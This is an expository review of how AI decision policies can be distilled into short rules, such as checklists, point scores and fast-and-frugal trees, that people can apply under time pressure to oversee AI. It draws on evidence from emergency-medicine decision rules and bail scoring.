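# Distilling AI decision policies into rules people can carry out under time pressure

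## Turning an AI policy into a rule a person can carry out

In research on AI decision-making, an executable rule is a short procedure that a person can follow without a computer to make roughly the decisions an AI system would make. Researchers distill such a rule by recording the system's decisions in many situations and fitting a much simpler model, such as a checklist or a decision tree with three questions, to those decisions.

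An overseer seldom has time to study a neural network while a patient waits or a power line overheats. We don't yet know whether a rule short enough to carry out under that pressure improves human oversight of AI, meaning people's ability to decide without the system, predict what it will do and catch its errors. The evidence below starts with emergency medicine and bail decisions, where short rules have a long record, then moves to a power-grid controller and proofs about how simple a faithful rule can be. Experiments on planning, a simulated kitchen and timed decisions follow, then studies of error-catching and of rules that misrepresent a bail model.

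### Policies and their short copies

A policy maps each situation, or state, to the action a decision-maker takes. For example, an AI system in an emergency department might read each arriving patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, blood oxygen and history, then choose between two actions, "doctor now" and "wait". One patient's information makes up a state. The policy is the complete list of choices for every possible patient, which is too long for anyone to write out.

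The term "policy distillation" goes back to Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015). *Policy Distillation* trained small neural networks (the students) to reproduce the outputs of larger ones that played Atari video games (the teachers). Students with a fifteenth of the parameters played about as well as their teachers. The smallest student saved computer memory and reached 84% of the teachers' scores on average, but its 62,000 parameters were still too many for a person to work through.

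Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, required that people who receive the description of a strategy can execute it themselves. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had proposed a similar test, that a person should be able to take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so a rule's format doesn't guarantee that people can carry it out. Lipton also distinguished the size of a whole tree from the length of one path through it. A nurse with one patient follows a single path, while a supervisor who wants to know how the tree treats patients in general has to understand all of it.

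The imaginary triage policy could shrink to any of the following forms. The thresholds are as fictional as the hospital.

| Form | The triage rule in that form |
|---|---|
| Checklist | "Doctor now" if any of these holds: blood oxygen below 92%, systolic blood pressure below 90, new confusion |
| Point score | Oxygen below 92%, 2 points; systolic pressure below 90, 2 points; pulse above 120, 1 point; age over 75, 1 point. "Doctor now" from 2 points up |
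| Short tree | Oxygen below 92%? If yes, doctor now. If no, newly confused? If yes, doctor now. If no, pulse above 120? If yes, doctor now; if no, wait |
| Flowchart | Measure oxygen. If it is below 92%, doctor now. If not, seat the patient, wait 15 minutes and measure again |
| Tip | "Never leave a newly confused patient in the waiting room" |

The short tree is what psychologists call a fast-and-frugal tree. The user answers one question at a time and can reach a decision after each. A flowchart can also include instructions to gather information or go back a step. Unlike everything above it in the table, the tip covers only a few patients and leaves the rest to the nurse's judgement, so its value depends heavily on which nurse receives it.

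### Fidelity and performance

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the rule and the AI choose the same action. With $\pi$ for the AI's policy, $\rho$ for the rule and $D$ for a stated distribution of situations,

$$F(\rho)=\Pr_{s\sim D}\left[\rho(s)=\pi(s)\right].$$

Any definition of how well a rule matches the AI must specify the distribution of cases. A triage rule that matches the AI on 95% of weekday patients may match it much less often on New Year's Eve. Researchers also use terms inconsistently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity.

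Performance is how good the outcomes are, regardless of whether the rule and the AI agree. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and the AI chooses "doctor now" for 100 of them. Of those 100, 20 have life-threatening conditions and 80 could have waited safely. The 900 who wait come to no harm. Each endangered patient who waits counts as 50 units of harm, and each unnecessary urgent examination counts as 1 unit. Two rules copy most of the AI's choices, but Rule A makes the 20 endangered patients wait and Rule B sends 60 of the other 900 straight to a doctor.

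| | Fidelity | Endangered patients left waiting | Needless urgent examinations | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Rule A | 98% | 20 | 80 | 1,080 |
| Rule B | 94% | 0 | 140 | 140 |

Rule A is the more faithful copy and by far the worse rule.

The same thing happens with real distilled policies. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled an AI pilot for LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft has to land by firing its engines, into a decision tree and a logistic regression. The regression computes a weighted sum for each action and takes the action with the highest. The tree agreed with the pilot in 78.0% of states and the regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned 45.6% of the pilot's return (its total reward over a landing) and the regression 198.4%. This pilot was one of the weaker ones in the study, which left a lot of room to beat it. *Interpret Policies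 in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) reports a copy with 82.9% fidelity that played Ms. Pac-Man badly and another with 54.7% fidelity that outplayed the AI it was copied from at Road Runner.

There is an exact account of why the two measures come apart. In tasks like landing, where each action changes the next situation, performance $J$ is the expected sum of rewards, with each further step into the future discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses an identity that locates the loss in the states where teacher and copy disagree. It can be written as

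$$J(\pi)-J(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s)\;\mathbf{1}\left[\rho(s)\neq\pi(s)\right]\;A^{\rho}(s,\pi(s)).$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted share of time the AI spends in state $s$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 where the rule and the AI disagree and 0 elsewhere. The last factor, the advantage, is the gain from taking the AI's action once in that state and following the rule afterwards, compared with following the rule throughout. So the loss weights each disagreement by this gain as well as by how often it occurs, while fidelity measures only how often the rule and the AI disagree.

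If we know only the disagreement rate $\epsilon$, we have to assume that every disagreement does as much harm as possible. The loss is then at most $2R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is useless once the rule departs from the AI in more than 1% of states, because it then exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies. On a small task with a key and a door, Garrido-Merchán obtained a bound about 13,700 times tighter (the median over fifteen runs) by taking the stakes into account.

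The advantage can also be negative, where the AI's action was a mistake, and a perfect copy reproduces that mistake. Garrido-Merchán then edited the distilled rules, keeping an edit only when an exact calculation confirmed a higher return. The edited rules beat a teacher with a capped training budget in all fifteen runs because they departed from the teacher's policy.

### Rules distilled from an AI and rules learned from outcomes

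A hospital could also make a triage card by fitting the rule to what later happened to patients instead of to the AI's choices. This card might look like one fitted to the AI's choices, but it would describe the course of illness rather than the AI's behavior.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, built both kinds of model. Their "mimic model" learned to reproduce the scores of an opaque system, and their "outcome model" learned from the same records to predict the actual events. One test used a Chicago Police score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data held 16 facts about each person, and the police had said which eight the score used. The mimic model gave weight to only those eight. The outcome model gave weight to the unused facts, which included race and sex, because they helped predict shootings. Anyone who used the outcome model to explain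 the police score would have been wrong about what went into it.

In another test, the opaque system was a point score that gave 3 points for one circumstance of a police stop and 1 point for each of two others. Distillation recovered exactly those points and assigned zero to everything else. This was an easy case because the system was already a short rule.

The distinction limits what we can conclude from the older evidence. Clinical decision rules, the short tested criteria doctors use at the bedside, are derived from data on patient outcomes, and many point scores in criminal justice are also derived from outcome data. Experience with them is evidence about whether people remember a short rule, apply it correctly and do better with it, but not about whether a short rule can accurately describe an AI, because these rules weren't made to describe one.

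### Three uses in oversight

A person may use a rule to decide without the AI, for example when the system is down or when someone wants a second opinion that does not depend on it. The rule succeeds if it gives people better outcomes than they achieve unaided, and if those outcomes are acceptably close to the AI's. Fidelity does not matter for this use, and rule B would work well. Skirzyński and colleagues evaluated their rules this way, by measuring how much the descriptions improved people's performance in simulated decision problems.

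A person may also use a rule to predict the AI and notice when it behaves unusually. Simulatability is how well someone can work out what a model will do from a description of it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with the model's output and predict the output when the case changes. A description helps if people predict better with it than without it. If the model is usually right, participants can score well by giving the right answer and ignoring the model, so Hase and Bansal balanced the cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. Only a few of the explanation methods they tried clearly helped, and participants' ratings of explanation quality did not predict which ones would.

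Qian and colleagues had 50 people work out what a distilled tree would do in Ms. Pac-Man and scored their answers against the tree. This tests whether people can read the tree, not whether they can predict the AI. If a tree matches the AI in 78% of situations, someone who reads it perfectly will still mispredict the AI in the other 22%.

Noticing departures is harder still. Suppose a software fault in the imaginary hospital makes the AI leave five of the 20 endangered patients waiting. A nurse who compares the AI with rule B sees 65 disagreements, of which 60 are harmless differences and five are the fault's errors. A nurse using rule A sees 15 disagreements, but none involve those five patients, because rule A would have left them waiting too. To catch such errors, a rule needs to match what the AI does when it is working properly in the cases where a fault would do damage. A high average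 agreement over all patients can hide a rule's failure to do this.

The remaining use of a rule is for deciding when to overrule the AI. An example is "If the patient takes beta blockers, ignore a 'wait'", because those drugs can hide a racing pulse. The rule succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. It should make people less likely to accept wrong recommendations (overreliance) without leading them to reject good ones. Writing such a rule requires a record of cases that the AI gets wrong and people get right. Copying the AI cannot produce the rule, because a perfect copy never disagrees with the original. Lipton made the underlying point that trust in a model depends on which cases it gets right as well as how often it is right, and that human supervision helps where the model errs on cases people judge correctly.

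### Compression loss and execution loss

When people decide by a rule in place of the AI, performance can go missing at two points. Compression loss is what disappears when the rule replaces the AI and everyone follows the rule perfectly. Execution loss is what disappears after that because people follow it imperfectly. Writing $J(h)$ for the performance of people working with the rule,

$$J(\pi)-J(h)=\underbrace{J(\pi)-J(\rho)}_{\text{compression loss}}+\underbrace{J(\rho)-J(h)}_{\text{execution loss}}.$$

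Under rule B the hospital's harm rose from 80 units to 140, a compression loss of 60. If hurried nurses skip a question and leave two endangered patients waiting, they add an execution loss of 100, for a total shortfall of 160. A twelve-item rule C would bring harm down to 100 if nurses followed it exactly, a compression loss of only 20. But if nurses lose their place in the longer list and leave four endangered patients waiting, the execution loss is 200 and the shortfall 220. With these mistakes, rule C would lead to more harm than rule B despite its smaller compression loss.

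Execution loss depends on the people as well as the rule. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models decision-makers who have a usual practice and adopt only part of what an algorithm recommends. The loss depends on that practice and on how closely they follow the recommendations. A nurse whose habits are already sound loses little by ignoring the rule. An experienced nurse can even do better than the rule by breaking it for a good reason that it omits.

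Researchers can compute compression loss without human participants if they have a simulator or good records. They can measure execution loss only by watching people use the rule, and if the rule is meant for emergencies, they need to watch people use it under time pressure.

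## Emergency-room rules for chest pain, ankles and head injury

Emergency doctors have relied on short decision rules for decades, and their experience shows whether people use such rules and make better decisions with them.

Chest pain was an early target because hospitals admitted many people with it unnecessarily. According to Hagen (1997), *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, over half of US chest-pain admissions were patients without acute cardiac ischemia (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle). Green and Smith (1988), in *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools*, reviewed 108 admissions for suspected ischemia at a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan. Doctors had put 97 of the 108 patients (90%) in the coronary care unit, but only 24 of the 108 (22%) had a heart attack. A coronary care bed cost $990 a day, compared with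 $597 for an ordinary bed with a heart monitor.

In *The power of simplicity*, Raab and Gigerenzer (2015) report that about 25% of the patients needed coronary care, and they attribute the admissions to doctors' fear of lawsuits. The hospital also encouraged doctors to use the unit for anyone with chest pain, however low the risk.

### A chart of 54 probabilities

The Heart Disease Predictive Instrument (HDPI) is a formula for the probability that a patient has acute ischemia. Its developers started with 57 variables and kept seven yes/no findings. With $x_i=1$ when a finding is present and 0 when it is absent, the version in Green and Smith comes to

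$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(3.17-1.00x_1-0.71x_2-0.42x_3-0.51x_4-0.77x_5-0.83x_6-1.13x_7\right)}.$$

The first four findings come from the patient's history: pain in the chest or left arm ($x_1$), that pain as the main complaint ($x_2$), an earlier heart attack ($x_3$) and use of nitroglycerin for chest pain ($x_4$). The other three come from the electrocardiogram (ECG) and concern the ST segment, a normally level stretch of the trace after each heartbeat's main spike, and the T wave that follows it. A flattened or straightened ST segment counts as $x_6$, and one raised or lowered by at least a millimeter counts as both $x_5$ and $x_6$. An inverted or unusually tall T wave counts as $x_7$.

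Calculating an exponential by hand is impractical at the bedside, so doctors used a programmable calculator or a pocket card listing 54 probabilities, from 4% to 90%.

In *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, Corey and Merenstein (1987) tried the instrument at a community hospital in Pittsburgh. Its probabilities matched the actual rates of ischemia well, and each took 30 to 60 seconds to work out. But once using it became optional, the doctors used it for 2 of 71 eligible patients.

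In Pittsburgh, Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the HDPI most, and all six said they learned nothing new from it. Only one minded the time it took. Some complained that a patient with an obvious heart attack on the ECG could get the same probability as a patient with an old conduction fault, and doctors who had seen such an error stopped trusting the number. These interviews point to different reasons for disliking the HDPI than the one Raab and Gigerenzer give, which is that physicians didn't understand it.

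They also had little chance to see the instrument help. It had cut unnecessary admissions by 30% in an earlier multicenter trial, which Corey and Merenstein calculate would change the decision for one chest-pain patient in 16.

### The trial that failed in Michigan

Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, tested the card at the Michigan hospital. For a year, they gave residents (doctors in training) the card every other week. The residents sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to coronary care in weeks with the card and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without it, so the card made no detectable difference.

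Yet both figures were far below the earlier 90%. The rate had already dropped to 56% in the six months before the trial. The only obvious change was a talk in November 1987, when Green showed a department meeting the hospital's admission record and explained the HDPI. In the six months after the trial, the rate was 64%. The share of heart attacks that residents caught did not fall.

When Green and Mehr interviewed the residents, some of them months later, none could recall the probabilities on the card, but they accurately remembered the findings those probabilities were based on. Green and Mehr concluded that the residents had learned which facts to look at and had stopped weighing facts that predict little. If so, they got most of the benefit of a statistical model from knowing which inputs it uses.

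The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The comparison was unplanned, the residents had changed between the periods, and colleagues often questioned low-risk admissions at department meetings. Hagen thought these months of informal feedback caused much of the change. But private physicians at the same hospital, who were not part of the program, kept sending patients to coronary care at about the old rate.

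### One patient through the three-question tree

Green and Mehr sketched a procedure to show how a doctor could match the HDPI without calculating anything. Later authors drew it as a tree.

1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment? If yes, coronary care. If no, go on.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If no, a regular monitored bed. If yes, go on.
3. Is any other HDPI finding present? If yes, coronary care. If no, a regular monitored bed.

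Suppose a 60-year-old man comes in with chest pain as his main complaint. He has never had a heart attack or taken nitroglycerin. His ST segment is normal, but his T waves are inverted. Under the tree, the normal ST segment takes the doctor to the second question, and the chest pain takes the doctor to the third. The inverted T waves count as another finding, so the man goes to coronary care. On the HDPI card his probability of ischemia is 42%, and the doctor would still have to decide whether that is high enough. If his T waves were normal, the card would show 19% and he would go to a regular bed under the tree.

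The tree cannot add findings together. Suppose a woman comes in mainly because she is short of breath. She also has some chest pain, an earlier heart attack, a nitroglycerin prescription and inverted T waves, but no ST change. Her probability on the card is 47%, higher than the man's, yet the tree sends her to a regular bed at the second question.

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* gives the tree's results for 89 patients, the number in Green and Mehr's trial year.

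| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tree says coronary care | 15 | 35 |
| Tree says regular bed | 0 | 39 |

It assigned all 15 patients with heart attacks to coronary care, a sensitivity of 100%. It also assigned 35 of the 74 patients without heart attacks there, a false-alarm rate of 47%.

With only 15 heart attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 78% to 100%. A tree that misses one heart attack in ten would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time. The residents had put 13 of the 15 patients in coronary care at admission, so the tree's advantage over them is two patients.

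The tree's reputation is stronger than this evidence supports. Raab and Gigerenzer write that the researchers developed and implemented it to replace the HDPI, that it beat both the HDPI and the physicians, and that physicians still use it. Green and Mehr reported only that it did about as well as the HDPI and the residents. They tested it on paper, after the fact, and their article doesn't describe any doctor using it. The simplest kind of point score, which counts the seven findings and sends anyone with more than two to coronary care, also did about as well.

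### How questions and exits trade misses against false alarms

A fast-and-frugal tree for choosing between two actions is a fixed sequence of $n$ yes/no questions with $n+1$ exits. At each question before the last, one answer leads to a decision and the other to the next question. At the last question, both answers lead to a decision. A full tree, in which every patient gets all the questions, has $2^n$ exits, so three questions give eight exits instead of four.

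After fixing the order of the questions, the designer must choose the exit at each question before the last. Either a "yes" sends the patient straight to coronary care or a "no" sends the patient straight to a regular bed. Three questions allow four trees. Suppose each finding is present in 80% of patients with a heart attack and 30% of patients without one, independently of the other findings. The four trees perform as follows.

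| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Who goes to coronary care | Missed, per 100 heart attacks | False alarms, per 100 patients without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: coronary care | Yes: coronary care | Anyone with at least one finding | 1 | 66 |
| Yes: coronary care | No: regular bed | Anyone with finding 1, or with both 2 and 3 | 7 | 36 |
| No: regular bed | Yes: coronary care | Anyone with finding 1 and at least one of 2 and 3 | 23 | 15 |
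| No: regular bed | No: regular bed | Only patients with all three | 49 | 3 |

The questions are the same in every row, but the exits differ. Green and Mehr's tree has the exits in the second row. If the hospital switched to those in the first row, and 22% of its patients had heart attacks as in Michigan, it would catch about 14 more heart attacks per 1,000 patients and send about 230 more people to coronary care unnecessarily, or about 16 false alarms for each additional heart attack caught. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary stays the hospital would accept to avoid one miss, which can't be determined from data on accuracy.

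The order of the questions matters because a patient who exits early never reaches the later ones. Of the 108 patients in Green and Smith's review, 28 had a raised or lowered ST segment and 78 had chest pain as their main complaint. A tree that starts with the ST segment sends those 28 to coronary care at once. If the chest-pain question came first and a yes still led straight to coronary care, 78 patients would go there after the first question.

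One simple recipe for choosing both is to alternate between the two kinds of exit. The designer uses the finding whose presence best predicts disease for an exit to coronary care, and the finding whose absence best predicts health for an exit to a regular bed. *Natural frequencies* reports that such trees, when built from 90% of the cases in 11 medical data sets, classified 74% of the remaining cases correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression, the kind of formula behind the HDPI. When both were built from only 15% of the cases, the trees did better than the regression, because the regression has more numbers to estimate.

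A computer can also search for a tree under an explicit limit on harm. In *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, Ek and Zachariah (2025) do this for treatments with serious side effects. Their method looks for the tree with the best health outcomes while capping the share of treated patients who get no benefit. The cap holds with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, as long as hidden differences between treated and untreated patients stay within an assumed bound.

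### How the Ottawa ankle rules came into use

A clinical decision rule goes through three stages before doctors have good reason to rely on it. Researchers derive it from one group of patients, validate it on others, and then test its impact, meaning whether it changes what doctors do and leaves patients better off. The Ottawa ankle rules went through all three stages, but Green and Mehr's tree never got past derivation.

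In the early 1990s doctors X-rayed nearly everyone with a twisted ankle, although most had no fracture. In *A Study to Develop Clinical Decision Rules for the Use of Radiography in Acute Ankle Injuries*, Stiell, Greenberg and colleagues (1992) had emergency physicians examine 750 adults and record 32 standard findings. The researchers checked whether two doctors who examined the same patient agreed on each finding, since a rule is of little use if its result depends on which doctor applies it. Then they searched for a combination of reliable findings that identified every patient with a significant fracture. The resulting rule caught all 70 significant ankle fractures, and 40% of the patients without one could have skipped the X-ray.

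A rule fitted to 70 fractures will naturally catch those 70, so Stiell and colleagues (1993) applied theirs to new patients. They used about 1,000 patients to refine the rule, partly by dropping a criterion about age, and then tested the refined version on 453 more. It caught all 50 ankle fractures in this last group, with a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 93% to 100%.

In its final form, a patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray only if at least one of these holds:

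- tenderness when the doctor presses the back edge or tip of the outer ankle bone
- the same tenderness at the inner ankle bone
- inability to take four steps, both right after the injury and in the emergency department

This matches the first row of the table above, where any single finding leads to action. It suits decisions where missing a fracture is much worse than taking an unnecessary X-ray. Bachmann and colleagues (2003) later pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients and found a sensitivity of almost 100% and modest specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom a rule correctly clears).

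In *Implementation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, Stiell and colleagues (1994) tested the rules' impact by introducing them at one hospital and using another for comparison. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital with the rules and rose by 2% at the other. Among patients without a fracture, those who went home without an X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department, compared with 116 minutes for those who were X-rayed, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. The researchers did not assign the hospitals at random, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

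Many doctors who use the ankle rules don't remember them correctly. Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2005) surveyed Canadian emergency physicians. About nine in ten said they used the rules always or most of the time, but fewer than half said they based their decisions mainly on them, and fewer than a third could correctly recall what was in them. So even a famous rule with three criteria can have an execution loss. Many of these doctors were probably using their own unvalidated versions of it.

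### Two Canadian rules and two different results

The same research group later wrote rules for two more dangerous injuries. The Canadian C-spine rule tells doctors when an alert, stable patient needs imaging of the neck. It works as a fast-and-frugal tree:

1. Is there a high-risk factor, meaning age 65 or over, a dangerous kind of accident, or tingling in the limbs? If yes, take images.
2. Is there a low-risk factor that makes it safe to test the neck's movement, such as having walked since the accident? If no, take images.
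3. Can the patient turn the head 45 degrees to both sides? If no, take images. If yes, the patient needs none.

The Canadian CT head rule is a checklist for patients with a minor head injury, such as those who briefly lost consciousness. Its five high-risk criteria are alertness still below normal two hours after the injury, a suspected open or depressed skull fracture, signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, repeated vomiting, and age 65 or over. In the derivation study of 3,121 patients, all 44 who needed neurosurgical treatment met at least one of these criteria. Two further criteria identify patients with less urgent brain injuries.

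Stiell and colleagues tested the impact of both rules in trials with almost the same design. They randomly chose six of the 12 Canadian hospitals in each trial to introduce the rule. Those six trained their doctors, adopted the rule as policy and put a reminder on the form for ordering a scan.

| Share of patients who had imaging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C-spine rule, hospitals with the rule | 61.7% | 53.3% |
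| C-spine rule, comparison hospitals | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| CT head rule, hospitals with the rule | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| CT head rule, comparison hospitals | 67.5% | 74.1% |

In the neck trial (2009), with 11,824 patients, imaging fell where doctors had the rule and rose where they didn't, and no one missed a fracture. In the head trial (2010), with 4,531 patients, CT scans became more common in both groups, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Both rules were highly accurate and the same people promoted them in the same way, so neither accuracy nor effort explains why only the neck rule reduced imaging. Perhaps CT scanners were becoming easier to access while doctors still feared missing a brain bleed more than ordering a scan, but the trial wasn't designed to test this.

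Chest-pain rules have had mixed results as well. Hagen describes a protocol based on 11 clinical and ECG findings that left admission rates unchanged when researchers gave doctors its results. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* describes a hospital that adopted a different rule, which sorts patients into four risk groups, as its standard of care after three months of training. Among patients who had no major complications, the share sent to less intensive units rose from 21% (42 of 198) to 36% (350 of 973). The increase came entirely from patients at very low risk, for whom the rule gave doctors grounds to do less. Of the patients who did have major complications, 33 of 35 went to closely monitored beds, compared with 8 of 9 before, but nine patients are too few to tell whether safety changed.

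### Rules compared with doctors' own judgement

A rule can reduce scans and still be no better than the doctor who uses it. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies in which researchers applied a rule and recorded the clinician's own opinion about the same patients. The studies contained 46 comparisons across 13 conditions.

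The rule and the clinicians missed a similar share of cases in 36 of the 46 comparisons, and in nine of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons. It missed fewer in the other two, but raised more false alarms in both.

A Dutch study of suspected heart trouble in general practice, *Evaluating possible acute coronary syndrome in primary care*, is typical. The best rule missed four cases, compared with eight for the doctors' judgement, but it produced 47.7% more false alarms. Doctors could have made a similar trade-off without a rule by referring more people. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences they found arose because the rules and the clinicians had different thresholds for calling someone ill.

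These comparisons test the rule against the doctor, with each deciding alone. Someone who uses a rule to check their own opinion might do better than either. The clinicians in such studies are also trained and have examined the patient. A rule is more useful to someone who has less experience or whose usual practice is as wasteful as it was in Michigan in 1985. Many overseers of an AI will know its task less well than a doctor knows chest pain, so a rule may help them more.

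### Short rules against machine learning

When a computer is available, how much a hospital loses by diagnosing heart attacks with a short rule instead depends on how long the doctor can wait. Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, studied heart attacks that do not raise the ST segment, which makes them harder to see on an ECG. The standard European rule relies on troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors measure it when the patient arrives and again an hour later, then compare the values and the change with fixed cut-offs. The rule sorts patients into three groups: heart attack ruled out, heart attack likely, and further observation needed.

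Champetier and colleagues trained models made of many small decision trees, whose scores a computer adds up. The models use six to eight variables, such as troponin, age, time since the pain began and ECG findings. In a test on patients from a separate German hospital, the model with two troponin measurements put 77.1% of patients in one of the two decided groups, compared with 72.8% for the short standard rule, with comparable safety. With only the measurement on arrival, the figures were 32.1% and 14.9%. The standard rule therefore left about 4 more patients in 100 undecided after the second blood test and about 17 more before it. Champetier and colleagues acknowledge that the way they set their thresholds may favor the models.

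At a children's emergency department in Portugal, a simple decision tree was about as accurate as neural networks. Viana, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of avoidable patients at triage in a Paediatric Emergency Department*, used 507,708 visits to predict which children would go home without any test, treatment or observation, so that nurses could send them to a fast track. All the trained models were between 70% and 72% accurate. The tree was at most four questions deep and used only the type of complaint and the triage level, and a nurse could apply it from a sheet of paper. The existing practice of sending the two least urgent triage levels to the fast track was even simpler, but it wrongly sent at least twice as many children there as any of the trained models did.

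In some results, short rules seem to outperform more complex methods. Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026) predicted delirium after surgery in 61,150 patients in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*. They measured each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 50% for guessing. Fast-and-frugal trees reached about 60%, while logistic regression, random forests and other standard methods scored 50% to 52%.

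This result is weaker than it looks. The other methods had sensitivities of 0% to 4% and specificities above 99%, so they classified almost every patient as free of delirium. Only 9% of the patients had delirium, and a model that flags patients only when delirium is more likely than not will rarely flag anyone in such a group. The researchers built the trees to maximize balanced accuracy, while the other methods apparently kept a standard cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the other methods might have matched or beaten the trees.

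The same study gives a good reason to validate rules. An earlier team had built a decision tree for delirium from carefully collected research data. On routine hospital records it scored 49%, no better than guessing, partly because the records lacked some of the information it needed and the researchers had to substitute other data. New cut-offs for the same questions raised the score to 54%. A rule that copies an AI could fail similarly if the people using it have worse information than the AI had.

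In older people who fall, by contrast, a short rule seems to work and machine learning doesn't. Stahl, Stüber and colleagues tried to predict bleeding inside the skull in 2,250 patients aged 65 or over, 158 of whom (7%) had a bleed (*Limited Predictability of Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage from Routine Pre-CT Clinical Variables*, 2026). They compared 1,224 combinations of learning algorithms and ways of preparing the data, then tested the best 20 on 563 patients they had set aside. Given one random patient with a bleed and one without, these models gave the higher risk to the patient with the bleed between 51.7% and 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

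Stahl and colleagues cite the Falls Decision Rule as a benchmark. It lets an older person who has fallen skip the CT scan if they did not hit their head, remember the fall, have no new neurological abnormality and are not frail. In a validation study with 800 patients, the rule had a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity of 31.9%, meaning it missed about one bleed in 50 and spared roughly a third of the patients without a bleed from a scan.

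The four-question rule's better results don't show that it is a better predictor than the 1,224 machine-learning models. Stahl and colleagues point out that the rule predicts clinically important bleeds, while their models had to predict any bleed visible on a scan. All their patients had been scanned, so doctors had probably filtered out many of the easy cases. The models also used 18 items routinely found in hospital records, such as age, medication and blood values, but no structured neurological examination or frailty rating, whereas the rule depends on someone examining the patient and asking about the fall. Stahl and colleagues recommend adding such examination findings to future models.

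Even a model that predicts better than doctors may not change their decisions. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies. Machine learning outperformed existing risk scores in every comparison and physicians in three out of four, though only three of the studies had a low risk of bias. In one of the few hospitals that used such a model in live care, doctors saw a neural network's output for 432 patients with chest pain and changed how they managed two of them.

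## Bail and seizure scores added up in the head

The Ottawa ankle rules took years of bedside research, but an analyst can produce a point score much faster where good records already exist. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only basic statistics and free software and produces scores small enough to add up mentally. Its main test was bail decisions, which judges often make quickly and without a computer.

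### Select, regress and round

The analyst first turns the facts of each past case into yes/no items, such as "aged 21 to 25". The analyst also limits the score to at most $k$ features and each item to at most $M$ points. The procedure then has three steps.

1. **Select.** Start with no features and keep adding the one that most improves a statistical model's fit, until there are $k$.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression to those features alone. It gives each item $j$ a coefficient $b_j$, a decimal number for how strongly the item raises or lowers the odds of the outcome.
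3. **Round.** Rescale the coefficients so that the largest becomes $M$, then round each to the nearest whole number, which gives the item's points $w_j$:

$$w_j=\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{M\,b_j}{\max_i|b_i|}\right).$$

The bail score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, based on their age and how many court dates they have missed before. Jung and colleagues print the final points but not the coefficients, so the coefficients in this table are invented to produce the real points. The largest is 1.40, so setting $M=3$ means multiplying every coefficient by 3/1.40, or about 2.14.

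| Item | Coefficient | Rescaled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 20 | 1.20 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Age 21 to 25 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2 |
| Age 26 to 30 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 2 |
| Age 31 to 50 (four groups) | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.64 to 1.29 | 1 |
| Age 51 or over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No missed court date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2 |
| Two | 1.20 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Three | 1.30 | 2.79 | 3 |
| Four or more | 1.40 | 3.00 | 3 |

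Rounding shortens the score further by merging neighboring groups. The judge releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A 24-year-old with one missed court date has 2 + 2 = 4 points, so the judge sets bail. A 40-year-old with the same record has 1 + 2 = 3 points and is released.

A judge could skip the addition, because using the score amounts to releasing everyone with no missed court dates, people aged 31 or older with one, and people aged 51 or older with two or more.

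### Tests against larger models

Jung and colleagues tested the recipe on 21 public datasets, each with a yes/no question that a person could plausibly learn to answer, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

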